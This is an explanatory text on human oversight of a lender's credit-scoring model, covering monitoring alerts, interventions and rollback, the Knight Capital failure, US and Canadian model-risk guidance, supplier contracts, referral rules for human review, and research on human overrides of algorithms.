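The default action prevents the problem in the hiring case, where each overseer could wait for another to act. It should be easy to reverse, because some alarms will be false. The lender must also have the staff to carry it out. Reviewing all 100 of the broker's weekly applications takes ten hours, which five reviewers can manage if they drop 100 other files. The last alert has the mildest default action because a change in incomes does not show that the model is wrong.

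Some of the engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed already used parts of this arrangement. Several firms had an on-call engineer who was mainly responsible for a model for a week or two. Some also treated a system as broken if it fell below a minimum standard, such as 95% accuracy for classifying images. Choosing the limits that trigger data alerts was harder. One engineer said that "no one knows how to set those predicate values".

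A firm can set a monitor's sensitivity by first deciding how many false alarms it can tolerate. *KAISEN* (2026) tested a monitor that tracked a clinical risk model's fairness gap between patients with commercial insurance and those with public insurance or none. The monitor adds up small deviations until the total crosses a limit. At one setting it detected 40 of 48 artificial shifts, after about 3,000 patients on average, but also raised 27 false alarms. A higher limit eliminated the false alarms in one group of patients but risked leaving a worse model in use for longer. *KAISEN* therefore recommends no standard setting. According to the paper, a principled choice requires the user to fix an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance and calibrate the monitor on its own population during a stable period.

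### When there are too many alerts

Suppose the lender checks 40 inputs in each of ten segments every working day, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. The data scientists will get an average of four false alarms a day, or about 260 a quarter. If one real problem occurs in that quarter, they have to find it among the false alarms.

*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on the interviews, reports that one engineer admitted to ignoring most alerts. The engineer estimated that 90% needed no immediate action and could remember only one critical alert in years. Some teams silenced alerts because of fatigue, so they could miss real drops in performance. Checks also became harder to interpret when the person who wrote them left the company.

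Experienced engineers preferred filtering the alerts themselves to receiving fewer of them, because they could learn something about the system even from a false alarm. This may work for someone who knows a system's usual patterns, but control then depends on that person staying. At one firm, new engineers found their first on-call shifts so confusing that they began by shadowing a colleague.

The lender could instead raise an alert only when a check fails on two consecutive days. If the false alarms are independent, this would cut them from four a day to about ten a year. Alerts would come a day later, and the model would settle another 1,650 applications in that time. This delay is reasonable for a slow shift in incomes but not for a broken data feed. The lender can also combine alerts with the same cause and use a weekly chart, rather than alerts, for any measurement that nobody would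 act on.

Alerts are useful only if people can deal with them in time. About 40% of the practitioners surveyed by Naveed, Grundy and colleagues needed from three days to more than a week to identify and fix a problem. In the same survey, 77% said they monitored their systems, whereas an earlier survey by Zimelewicz and colleagues found that most models in use went unmonitored. Both findings can be true, since someone who monitors one model may neglect several others. Neither finding shows how much harm monitoring prevents.

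There is little independent evidence on that question. In a review by Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 78 sources presented a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 reported no formal evaluation and only nine had tested the method or tool in live use. A firm that buys a monitoring tool should therefore keep its own record of which alerts led to a correction and which problems its staff first heard about from customers.

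## Changing, rolling back and switching off a model

When an alert turns out to be a real problem, the credit manager has to decide what to change. Gaube and colleagues count a wide range of actions as interventions, from correcting one output to halting a process or redesigning the system. The lender has seven main ways to intervene in its model, from the smallest change to the system to the largest:

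| Intervention | Who may order it | How fast it works | New errors it can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the threshold | Credit manager | Same day | Different outcomes for people whom the model scored correctly |
| Add a rule | Credit manager, once a data scientist has tested it | One or two days | Conflicts with other rules, or a rule that outlives its purpose |
| Exclude a group of cases | Credit manager, or any reviewer for one broker until the next working day ends | Same day | Delays for the group, and fewer reviews for everyone else |
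| Remove an input | Lending committee | Six weeks, plus testing | Worse predictions for people the input described well |
| Retrain on newer records | Lending committee | Six weeks, plus testing | New faults, or the old fault learned again |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Credit manager, or the data scientist on call | Minutes, if someone has tested it | The earlier version's faults, or a mismatch with current data |
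| Switch the model off | Credit manager, or the operations manager in her absence | Minutes | A backlog and hurried decisions |

A small change can affect many people. If 700 applicants a week score between 6% and 8%, lowering the threshold to 6% would refuse all of them, although most would have repaid. The lower threshold would also do little about the broker whose applicants became riskier in June. If the model gives those applicants scores of around 4%, they will still get loans.

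Excluding the broker's applications from automatic decisions would stop most of the harm the same day, but would take ten hours of reviewers' time a week. The model would still be faulty, so the data scientists would also need to remove the broker's code. They have to train a new model without it rather than leave the field blank, because the old model's other numbers were all fitted with the code included. They then have to check that another input, such as the postcodes around the broker's office, has not taken its place.

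Retraining on newer records would not be enough. In October, the newest loans with a full year of outcomes date from the previous October, eight months before the broker changed its clientele, so a model that still used the code would learn the old pattern again. Rolling back would not help either. A rollback is the right remedy when a change to the system caused the problem, but here the applicants changed, and any earlier version that used the code would have the same fault.

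The lender should make it easier to stop a model than to start one. The credit manager can restrict or withdraw the model on her own, but she needs the committee's approval to put a new one into use. Every temporary rule or exclusion should have an end date, or the lender will accumulate restrictions whose purpose nobody remembers.

### Disregard, override, reverse and stop safely

The draft European standard on human oversight that DIN published in August 2026 names four intervention functions: disregard, override, reverse and "safe state transition". They correspond to powers in Article 14 of the AI Act. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI agency, considers these powers decisive for the level of human oversight a system has. At the lender they could work like this:

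- **Disregard.** A reviewer sees that the income field is corrupted, ignores the score and decides from the applicant's payslips. She may still reach the same result as the model.
- **Override.** A reviewer replaces a recommendation to refuse with an approval before the letter goes out.
- **Reverse.** The complaints officer gets a refusal reconsidered after the applicant has received it, and the lender offers her the loan.
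- **Safe state transition.** The credit manager stops the model, and every unfinished application goes to a place where it can do no further harm.

The lender has to define the safe state in advance. When the model is switched off, the lender's software will approve everyone if it treats a missing score as zero, and refuse everyone if it treats a missing score as a failure. A safer arrangement is to hold new applications in a queue, stop all automatic letters and tell applicants when to expect an answer. The queue needs a time limit, because waiting can also harm someone who needs a car to get to work. In other businesses, stopping may be more dangerous than continuing. A smart insulin pump, one of AESIA's examples, could leave a patient without insulin if it simply stopped.

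The draft standard also has clauses on reaction times and on systems where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The lender's model is slow enough for a person to stop. Its 8,250 automatic decisions, spread over a 35-hour week, average about four a minute, so a 15-minute delay would allow about 60 more.

### Releasing a new version

Suppose the data scientists have trained a model without the broker's code. AESIA advises overseers to pay special attention whenever a new version of a model or its data comes into use. The lender could release its new model in six steps:

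1. **Independent validation.** A data scientist who did not build the model checks the label, the records and the code. She tests the model on loans held back from training and looks for kinds of applicant on whom it fails.
2. **A trial run without effect on decisions.** For two weeks, both models score all 20,000 applications, but the lender acts only on the old model's recommendations. If the two disagree on 600 applications, reviewers read a random 100 of them, which takes ten hours. The trial can reveal missing inputs and strange scores, but not whether people whom the old model refused would have repaid.
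3. **A rollback test.** The data scientists switch to the new model and back again on a copy of the live system. They then check that the old model gives 1,000 stored applications the same scores as before.
4. **Limited release.** The new model decides a random 5% of applications, or 500 a week, for four weeks.
5. **Comparison with the old model.** At an approval rate of 60%, the limited release produces 1,200 loans. If 2% of borrowers usually miss their first payment, the lender should expect about 24 missed payments, and 48 would be a strong reason to stop. The credit manager sets the stopping point before the release, so that nobody can move it to suit the results.
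6. **Approval.** The lending committee approves the model, rejects it or limits its use. It records the version, the evidence and the date of the next review.

A limited release is poor at detecting problems in small groups. Only about 12 of the 1,200 loans would come through the broker, so the lender should keep sending the broker's applications to reviewers until it has enough evidence about them.

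A rollback has to restore the settings as well as the model. Suppose the new model's scores are on average one percentage point lower, and the lender has lowered the threshold from 8% to 7% to match. If the data scientists restore the old model but leave the threshold at 7%, the lender will refuse people it would have approved before the release.

*Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's financial regulator, OSFI, takes effect on 1 May 2027. It distinguishes the people who own, develop, review, approve and use a model, though one person may have several of these roles. It also links the level of authority needed to approve a model to the model's risk. At the lender, the credit manager could approve a change of threshold, but the committee would have to approve a new credit model. Since the committee meets only once a quarter, it should authorise two members to act between meetings.

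### Knight Capital's failed rollback

In August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital made a software failure worse by trying to roll back. Its trading software used rules written by programmers, not a model trained on data. The American securities regulator, the SEC, describes the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

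Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight added new code so that customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on 1 August. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, which had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the part of Power Peg that counted completed trades, and did not retest the function. Without that count, Power Peg would keep sending orders after filling the customer's order.

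Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked his work. Installing it in stages gave little protection, because the orders the code was meant to handle did not arrive until 1 August. That morning, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth activated Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades.

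Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected the limit to the software that sent the orders.

Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Orders were still arriving with the flag meant for the new code, but in the old code that flag started Power Peg, so those seven servers began to run it too. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million on them.

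The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the failure. It also found that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting it would have limited the loss even if nobody understood the cause. The lender should likewise stop the model before investigating whenever errors are accumulating quickly and a delay in decisions would do little harm.

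### Effective challenge and the end of SR 11-7

Knight's initial review of its controls, done before the failure, mostly listed them and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the order-sending software malfunctioned. American bank regulators call a more probing kind of review "effective challenge".

The term "effective challenge" comes from *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers usually call SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it with the OCC, which supervises national banks. The guidance defines effective challenge as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. These people need the right incentives, competence and influence. The lender's validator would have poor incentives if her bonus depended on releasing the model on time. She would lack competence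 if she could not follow the code, and influence if the lead data scientist could ignore her report.

A model's users can also challenge it, but the 2011 guidance warns that they are less likely to question results that benefit them. For example, the lender's sales staff might complain when the model refuses good customers, but not when it approves too many of the broker's customers. The guidance also accepts cautious adjustments to a model's inputs or outputs, but not as an excuse to avoid improving the model.

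On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The Federal Reserve listed SR 11-7 as superseded in letter SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps effective challenge, which takes expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. It emphasises the rigour of validators' reviews more than their place in the organisation.

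The new guidance is narrower, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It covers complex quantitative models, including machine learning, but excludes simple arithmetic, rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it, and generative AI. Banks will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, but regulators may still act against violations of law, or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. In the bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models and said the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI.

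A bank that still cites SR 11-7 as the current standard is out of date, but the idea of effective challenge remains useful to any firm. The agencies based both versions of the guidance on supervisory experience and contact with the industry, so neither provides experimental evidence that effective challenge reduces errors.

Under the 2026 guidance, validation generally comes before a model's first use, but an urgent business need may justify using the model sooner. In that case the bank should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned, and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. If the lender had to replace a broken model over a weekend, it could let the new one approve only small loans until the validator had finished.

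### Approving retrained models automatically

A firm that frequently retrains a model may not have time to put every version through six steps. It can instead approve a set of limits in advance and let software release any version that stays within them. People then control the rule for accepting new versions rather than approving each one.

The lending committee might allow automatic retraining on these conditions:

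- The label, the inputs and the learning algorithm stay the same, and the new records pass all the usual checks.
- The new version is at least as accurate as the current one on recent loans held back from training.
- On a fixed set of 10,000 past applications, no more than 2% of recommendations change.
- No group's approval rate moves by more than one percentage point.
- The software keeps the previous version ready for a rollback and tells the credit manager about every release.

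A version that fails any condition waits for a person to approve it. The limits also need to prevent gradual change, because twelve monthly versions could each change 2% of recommendations, and together change as many as 24%, without any of them breaking the rule. The software should therefore compare each version with the last one a person approved, as well as with the previous version.

Approving each version individually is slower but can catch problems that no one thought to measure. A validator might notice that a new version relies heavily on the time of day people apply, even though its accuracy and approval rates look normal. But if she had to approve a version every day, she would probably check little more than the software does.

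The right choice depends on how quickly the outcomes arrive. A shop that forecasts tomorrow's demand for bread learns the actual demand in a day, and a bad forecast wastes only some bread, so daily retraining within limits makes sense. The lender waits a year for its labels, and retraining weekly would add only one week of old loans at a time, so it has time to approve each version individually.

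Canadian financial firms asked their regulator, OSFI, how they could meet a requirement to approve model changes when some models change constantly. In the letter accompanying *Guideline E-23*, OSFI advised them to set their own criteria for deciding when a self-learning model has materially changed. This gives firms flexibility, but a firm could set the criteria so loosely that no change counts as material.

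### When a supplier holds the model

Many firms buy their models, and the supplier keeps the training data and the weights, which are the numbers inside the model. If the lender sends applicants' details to a supplier and receives a score, it cannot retrain the model or remove an input from it. It can still choose the threshold, add rules, exclude groups of applicants, correct the details it sends or stop using the score.

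Under the 2026 American guidance, a bank should understand how a supplier's model works and how well it performs, even if it never sees the supplier's code, data or methods. The bank, or an outside expert, should validate the model, monitor it and compare its outputs with real outcomes. A supplier's overall accuracy figure is weak evidence of how well the model will work on the lender's own applicants. The lender could test the score on 5,000 of its past loans, using only what it knew when each person applied. It should also ask whether the supplier trained the model on any of the same loans, because that would make the results look too good.

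A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, needs similar treatment even if the firm uses it for one narrow task. Suppose the lender uses one to read payslips and copy each applicant's income into a form. The lender controls the written instructions, the permitted format of the answer and the checks on the result, but not how the supplier trains the model. The American guidance excludes generative AI, so it would not cover this tool, but it advises banks to apply their own governance to anything it leaves out.

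The lender can keep 500 payslips with known incomes as a test. If the current version misreads five of them and a new one misreads 15, the update would raise the number of wrong incomes from about 100 to 300 in every 10,000 payslips. The lender should run the test before accepting an update, and once a week in case the supplier has changed something without notice. The lender should also save its instructions and settings with the model's version number, since a change to any of them can change the answers.

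Some of the control has to come from the contract. The lender should ask for:

- **Version fixing.** The supplier keeps the same version running until the lender agrees to change, or until an agreed retirement date. A name such as "latest" can refer to a different model every month.
- **Notice of updates.** The supplier gives 60 days' notice, describes the change and keeps both versions available during that time. Urgent security fixes may need a shorter period.
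- **Testing and information.** The lender may run its own tests and publish the results to its auditors and regulators. The supplier discloses known limitations, reports faults promptly and says in outline where the training data came from.
- **Exit.** The supplier continues the service for six months after either side ends the contract, and returns the lender's records in a form that other software can read.

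AESIA also expects the deployer to use acceptance tests to check that a system meets its legal requirements, and the provider to keep supporting the system once it is in use. But contractual rights are of little use if the supplier cannot meet its obligations. Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Canadian rules, warns that many AI suppliers may not yet have the governance, validation and reporting that the rules call for.

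A small lender may also have too little bargaining power to get these terms. It could then limit the supplier's model to tasks that its own staff can check and take over. Reading payslips is suitable because a person can compare the model's answer with the document. Credit scoring is much less suitable if nobody at the lender can explain or replace the score.

A lender with a good exit clause still needs a replacement for the model. It should know which other supplier it would use, or keep a simple model of its own, and try the alternative on real applications at least once a year.

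### Fallback staff and spare capacity

If the lender switches off its model, reviewers who are already at capacity will also have to handle the applications the model used to decide. They will have only about a minute for each file, which is too little time to review it properly.

Suppose the lender has written simple rules for clear cases, such as approving small loans to existing customers who have always repaid, and the rules settle 5,000 of the week's 10,000 applications. Reviewers can take 1,750 of the other 5,000. The remaining 3,250 would need ten more people, at 350 applications each. They could come from other departments, but only if they already know how to judge an application, have access to the software and have managers who will release them the same day. People used to seeing a score may also have lost some skill in deciding without one.

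The simple rules would make different mistakes from the model. For example, they would treat a customer who repaid a loan last year as safe even if she has just lost her job. Decisions made by the rules would still be automated decisions in law, so applicants would need the same safeguards as before. If the lender cannot keep up with applications using the rules and the extra staff, it should stop accepting some of them instead of letting the queue grow.

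The lender should practise the fallback on a day's applications twice a year, and make sure everything returns to normal afterwards. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend test of its disaster recovery system, and one of its trading desks was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday. The SEC found that Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist, but did not consider whether its controls could stop erroneous orders that had other causes.

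Retiring a model needs similar care. According to Torys, the Canadian guideline calls for firms to warn everyone concerned and watch for effects on other systems. For example, the lender's debt collection team might use the credit score to decide whom to phone first. If the scores stop updating and nobody tells the team, it will keep using old ones.

### Finding and repairing past decisions

Stopping a faulty model does not help the people already affected by its errors. Suppose an update raises the share of wrong recommendations from 3% to 8%, and the lender takes four weeks to notice. Of the 40,000 applications in that time, 3,200 receive a wrong recommendation instead of the usual 1,200. For simplicity, assume that reviewers caught none of the 2,000 extra errors.

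Reading all 40,000 files again would take 4,000 hours, or 23 weeks if the five reviewers did nothing else. With good records, the lender can find most of the extra errors much faster. The data scientists run the previous version of the model on the same applications and list those on which the two versions disagree. Suppose there are 2,600. The results might be:

| | Faulty version right | Faulty version wrong |
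|---|---|---|
| Previous version right | 36,500 | 2,300 |
| Previous version wrong | 300 | 900 |

Reviewers would need 260 hours, about a week and a half of the team's time, to read the 2,600 disagreements, and would find up to 2,300 wrong decisions. The faulty version was right on the other 300, so the lender should not just replace every disputed decision with the previous version's answer. The review would miss the 900 cases that both versions got wrong, which would also have gone unnoticed without the update.

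This method works only if the lender can reconstruct each decision. It needs to store these records:

| Record | Why the lender needs it |
|---|---|
| The inputs exactly as the model received them | The applicant's current file may have changed |
| The versions of the model and of the software that prepares its inputs | To find every decision that the faulty update affected |
| The threshold, rules and exclusions in force | To separate a wrong score from a wrong setting |
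| The score and the recommendation | To check that the reconstruction gives the original result |
| The reviewer's decision and reasons, if any | To take account of evidence that the model did not have |
| What the lender did, and when | To know whom to contact and what it can still reverse |
| Any later correction | To avoid repairing the same case twice |

The version record also shows when the problem started. If the first alert came in the third week and the lender searched only from then, it would miss everyone misjudged in the first two weeks.

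The draft standard prEN 18229-1 of May 2026, a companion to the one DIN published, covers logging. The categories of events to log include those that help people analyse hazardous situations, may indicate a substantial modification, or help a deployer monitor the system. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be too short for the lender, because some faults will show up only when borrowers default. But the logs contain personal data, so the lender also needs to set a date for deleting them and justify it.

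Suppose 1,500 of the 2,300 people were wrongly refused and 800 wrongly approved. The lender can write to the refused applicants, admit the mistake and offer a new decision. Some will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher price, and the lender should consider compensating them. The lender cannot simply demand its money back from the 800 borrowers, who may already have spent it. It can contact them before they miss a payment and offer smaller instalments to anyone who is struggling.

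Comparing model versions finds far fewer wrong decisions when the world has changed rather than the model, because both versions may be wrong about the same people. In the broker's case, the lender needs the broker's identity on each application record to find the affected applications. At 100 a week, there would be about 1,700 from the start of June to the end of September, and reviewers could read them all in 170 hours, just under one week of the team's time. Without the broker's identity on the records, they would have to look for those 1,700 among about 170,000.

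## Choosing which cases a person reviews

The lender would have fewer past decisions to repair if its reviewers had read the right applications before the letters went out. But five people cannot read 10,000 applications a week properly, so the lender has to choose between three arrangements. Reviewers can look at every application, only at those that the lender refers to them, or at a sample of decisions that have already taken effect. The draft European standard's three categories of oversight measure seem to follow similar lines. These conditions favour each arrangement:

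| | Review every case | Refer selected cases | Review after the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from one mistake | Severe | Severe in some cases, small in most | Small |
| Reversibility | Nobody can undo it | Undoing it is costly | Staff can undo it easily |
| Time to act | Every case can wait | Some cases can wait | No case can wait |
| Staff | Enough to review everything fully | Enough for the doubtful cases | Enough for a sample |
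| What people know that the model does not | Something about almost every case | Something about recognisable kinds of case | Little about single cases, more about patterns |

Courts make few decisions about whether to take a child into care, and each is grave, so a person should make all of them. Shops make many pricing decisions, and each matters far less. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe how algorithms price the vast majority of products at the online retailer Zalando, while managers monitor the prices and can override them. A manager who notices a wrong price can change it the same day.

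In lending, a wrong refusal is easier to reverse than a wrong approval, which is a reason to have a person review doubtful approvals before they are issued and check some refusals afterwards. But under the GDPR, a refusal that a person reviews only afterwards still counts as a solely automated decision, which is a reason to review refusals before they are issued instead.

### What five reviewers can read

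The lender's reviewers have time to spend 63 seconds on every application or to give 1,750 a week (17.5%) a full six-minute review. Three-minute reviews would double that number to 3,500, but reviewers would have time to read only the application form, not the bank statements, and may learn little that the model did not already use.

The team can read 1,750 only if nobody is ill, on holiday or in a meeting. With one reviewer away, it can read only 1,400. The lender could limit reviews to the 4,000 applicants whom the model refuses each week, but reviewing them all in full would take 400 hours a week and require 12 reviewers.

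### A rule for referring cases

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims of oversight. In a handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, they look for inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, people and the system together perform better than either would alone. Referral is a kind of handover, so the lender needs a way to recognise applications beyond the model's competence.

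*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gave a rule for choosing which cases a person reviews. It described the best trade-off between making errors and declining to decide, for systems that recognise patterns. Engineers call declining to decide a "reject option", where "reject" refers to the model's prediction, not the applicant.

To apply the rule, the lender compares the expected cost of leaving a recommendation alone with the expected cost of referring it. Suppose one in five wrongly approved borrowers defaults, at an average loss of £2,000. A wrong approval then costs £400 on average. Suppose also that a wrong refusal costs the same in lost interest and harm to the applicant, that a review costs £5 of a reviewer's time, and that reviewers get 4% of referred cases wrong. If *p* is the chance that the model's recommendation is wrong:

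- Leaving the recommendation alone costs £400 × *p*.
- Referring it costs £5 + (4% × £400) = £21.

Referral is cheaper when £400 × *p* is more than £21, or when *p* is above 5.25%. This cutoff is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a mistake (1.25%), plus the reviewers' own error rate (4%). Even if reviews were free, the lender should not refer a case that the model is less likely than the reviewer to get wrong. If reviewers got 10% of referred cases wrong, the cutoff would rise to 11.25%.

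The chance of error is not the credit score. An applicant with a 30% chance of default is a clear refusal, and the model is probably right to recommend one. Recommendations are most doubtful when the score is close to the 8% threshold, where a small mistake about the applicant's details could change the result. The lender can estimate the chance of error by having reviewers decide a sample of past files from each range of scores. It might find this:

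| Distance of the score from the threshold | Applications a week | Chance that the recommendation is wrong | Wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 point | 700 | 15% | 105 |
| 1 to 3 points | 1,400 | 7.5% | 105 |
| More than 3 points | 7,900 | 1.1% | 90 |
| All | 10,000 | 3% | 300 |

By Chow's rule, the lender should refer the first two groups, or 2,100 applications a week. That is 350 more than the reviewers can read. If the lender refers them all, the queue will grow by 350 a week, and after ten weeks a newly referred applicant will wait two weeks for an answer. The lender could hire a sixth reviewer to read the extra 350. Each additional review would cost £21 and reduce the expected cost of mistakes by £30, so the hire would save the lender a net £3,150 a week. Until it does, the lender should refer the most doubtful applications first and leave the other 350 to the model.

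With five reviewers, the referred files would contain about 184 of the 300 wrong recommendations. If the reviewers got 4% of the 1,750 files wrong, they would leave 70 mistakes, and the weekly total would fall from 300 to about 186. If the lender picked the 1,750 files at random, they would contain only about 53 wrong recommendations. At the same error rate, the reviewers would still leave 70 mistakes, and the total would rise to about 318. They would probably make fewer mistakes on the randomly picked files, which would be easier, but they would also have much less to correct.

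### When the model is confidently wrong

Chow's rule gives the best result only if the estimated chances of error are right. If the lender's estimates put the chance of error for some self-employed applicants at 3% when it is really 9%, the lender will leave them to the model at an expected cost of £36 each, when referring them would cost £21. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) notes that the rule is not appropriate when the scores are inexact estimates from data, as they are in practice. Hendrickx and colleagues prefer a method that sets the cutoff from the model's measured error rates and the costs of each outcome. They also describe using different cutoffs for different kinds of case.

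Choosing a better cutoff does not help if a misleading score is far from the threshold. The broker's riskier applicants have scores of around 4%, well below the threshold, so the lender would count them among its safest automatic approvals. The woman whose income the lender misrecorded scored 30%, so she would count as one of its clearest refusals. A referral rule based on the model's confidence would send none of these applicants to a reviewer.

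Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a model to abstain. One is ambiguity, where the model cannot recover the true relation between the inputs and the outcome, perhaps because an important fact is missing. The other is novelty, where a case is too unlike the training data. A firm can detect novelty with a separate filter that checks each case before the model scores it. The filter works with any model, but it cannot use the model's past mistakes because it has no information about the model's predictions.

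A novelty filter might well stop an applicant whose yearly rent is more than three times her recorded income. But it would probably pass the broker's applicants, because each one looks like people the lender has lent to before. The lender therefore needs two more ways to choose cases for review.

**Rule-based referral** uses information that people have but the model lacks. The operations manager might refer every application from a broker that has changed owners, every applicant whose documents disagree with the form, and everyone who contests a refusal. The manager can also use Chow's rule to judge these referral rules. If a referral rule sends 100 files a week to reviewers and the model is wrong about fewer than five of them, the referral rule costs more than it saves. The lender may still keep it for other reasons, such as an applicant's legal right to human intervention.

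**Random referral** gives every application some chance of a full review, however confident the model is. The lender could draw the weekly sample of 50 automatic decisions described earlier before the letters go out, so that reviewers can correct any mistakes. At the costs given above, each review loses about £16, or £800 a week for the sample. In return, the lender finds out whether its other estimates are right. After a year, it would have 2,600 files and could expect to estimate the error rate among confident recommendations to within about 0.4 percentage points. It could also draw at least one file a week from every broker.

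The week's 1,750 reviews might then go to these applications:

| Reason for review | Applications |
|---|---|
| Score less than 1 point from the threshold | 700 |
| Score 1 to 3 points from the threshold, nearest first | 700 |
| Conflicting documents, contested refusals and other rules | 200 |
| The suspect broker | 100 |
| Random sample | 50 |

### When reviewing every case does harm

A manager may prefer to avoid these choices by having the reviewers check all 10,000 applications. The reviewers would then see every wrong recommendation, but they would also see every right one and could make some of those worse.

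Suppose reviewers who spend 63 seconds on each file catch and correct 150 of the 300 wrong recommendations. If they also overturn 150 of the 9,700 correct recommendations, or about 1.5%, they add as many mistakes as they fix. Each reviewer would reach that rate with only six wrong overrides in a day of 400 files. The lender also pays £8,750 a week for the reviewers' time, equal to the cost of about 22 mistakes. Including that expense lowers the break-even rate to about 1.3%.

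In general, reviewers reduce the number of mistakes only if they make more right overrides than wrong ones. The break-even rate is the number of errors they catch divided by the number of correct recommendations they see, so it depends heavily on which files they get. If reviewers catch half the errors in each group:

| Distance of the score from the threshold | Errors caught | Correct recommendations | Break-even rate of wrong overrides |
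|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 point | 52.5 | 595 | 8.8% |
| 1 to 3 points | 52.5 | 1,295 | 4.1% |
| More than 3 points | 45 | 7,810 | 0.6% |
| All | 150 | 9,700 | 1.5% |

A reviewer who wrongly overturns 3% of correct recommendations would help in the first two groups but do harm in the third. Giving her every file would therefore do more harm than good, even though she helps with the doubtful ones. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If wrong overrides typically did twice as much harm as the errors reviewers catch would have done, each break-even rate would halve.

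### Experiments on people and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper expresses differences in performance in standard deviations, using Hedges' *g*, so that results from different tasks can be compared.

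On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI. A firm with an accurate model should care most about the second comparison, since it could use the model alone. If the law requires a person to make the decision, the comparison with people alone is more relevant.

The result depended strongly on who was better at the task. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by an average of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one experiment that used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for different tasks:

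| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The meta-analysis's tentative explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the lender's referral rule. Reviewers get 4% of files wrong, so they are better than the model near the threshold, where it gets 15% wrong, and worse than it on the 7,900 clear cases. The comparison is only suggestive because the meta-analysis compared whole experiments, not easy and hard cases within a task.

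The experiments also provide little evidence about referral itself. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Results varied widely between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the tasks researchers choose may not represent how firms use AI.

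A newer analysis by the same team has a similar result for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but among the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, they fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. Results were better when people and AI divided the work, though the researchers call this finding exploratory. They excluded simple predictive models, so the analysis does not cover systems like the lender's. The AI agents may also have misread papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

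### Overrides in hiring and retail

Experienced staff making real decisions may know more than participants in an experiment. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied managers at 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs, such as data entry or call centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants' potential as green (highest), yellow or red (lowest). Managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone they chose.

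Introducing the test raised the average time that new workers stayed by about 15%, according to *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. This mattered to the firms because half of their workers left within 99 days, after weeks of paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues then counted exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while passing over a green one. They reasoned that if managers made exceptions mainly because they had better information, those who made more exceptions should end up with better workers. Instead, across 445 managers and 91,000 hires, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with workers staying 6% to 7% less time. The researchers conclude that managers often overruled the test because of bias or mistaken judgement.

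Managers passed over some applicants and then hired them in a later month. The greens among them stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired before them and about 4% longer than the yellows hired before them, though the 4% estimate was imprecise.

The main weakness is that the data did not include job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned the job down would appear to have made an exception. The pattern persisted when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes this explanation less likely. Managers might also have chosen people who would leave sooner but work faster, but the researchers found no sign of that in output figures from six of the firms. Still, the firms did not assign discretion at random, so managers who made many exceptions may have differed in other ways.

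A field experiment can deal with that problem more directly. Kesavan and Kushwaha ran one at a car parts retailer where merchants could override a data-driven stock management tool, and reported it in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020). Overall, the overrides reduced profitability, by 5.77% in the published version of the study.

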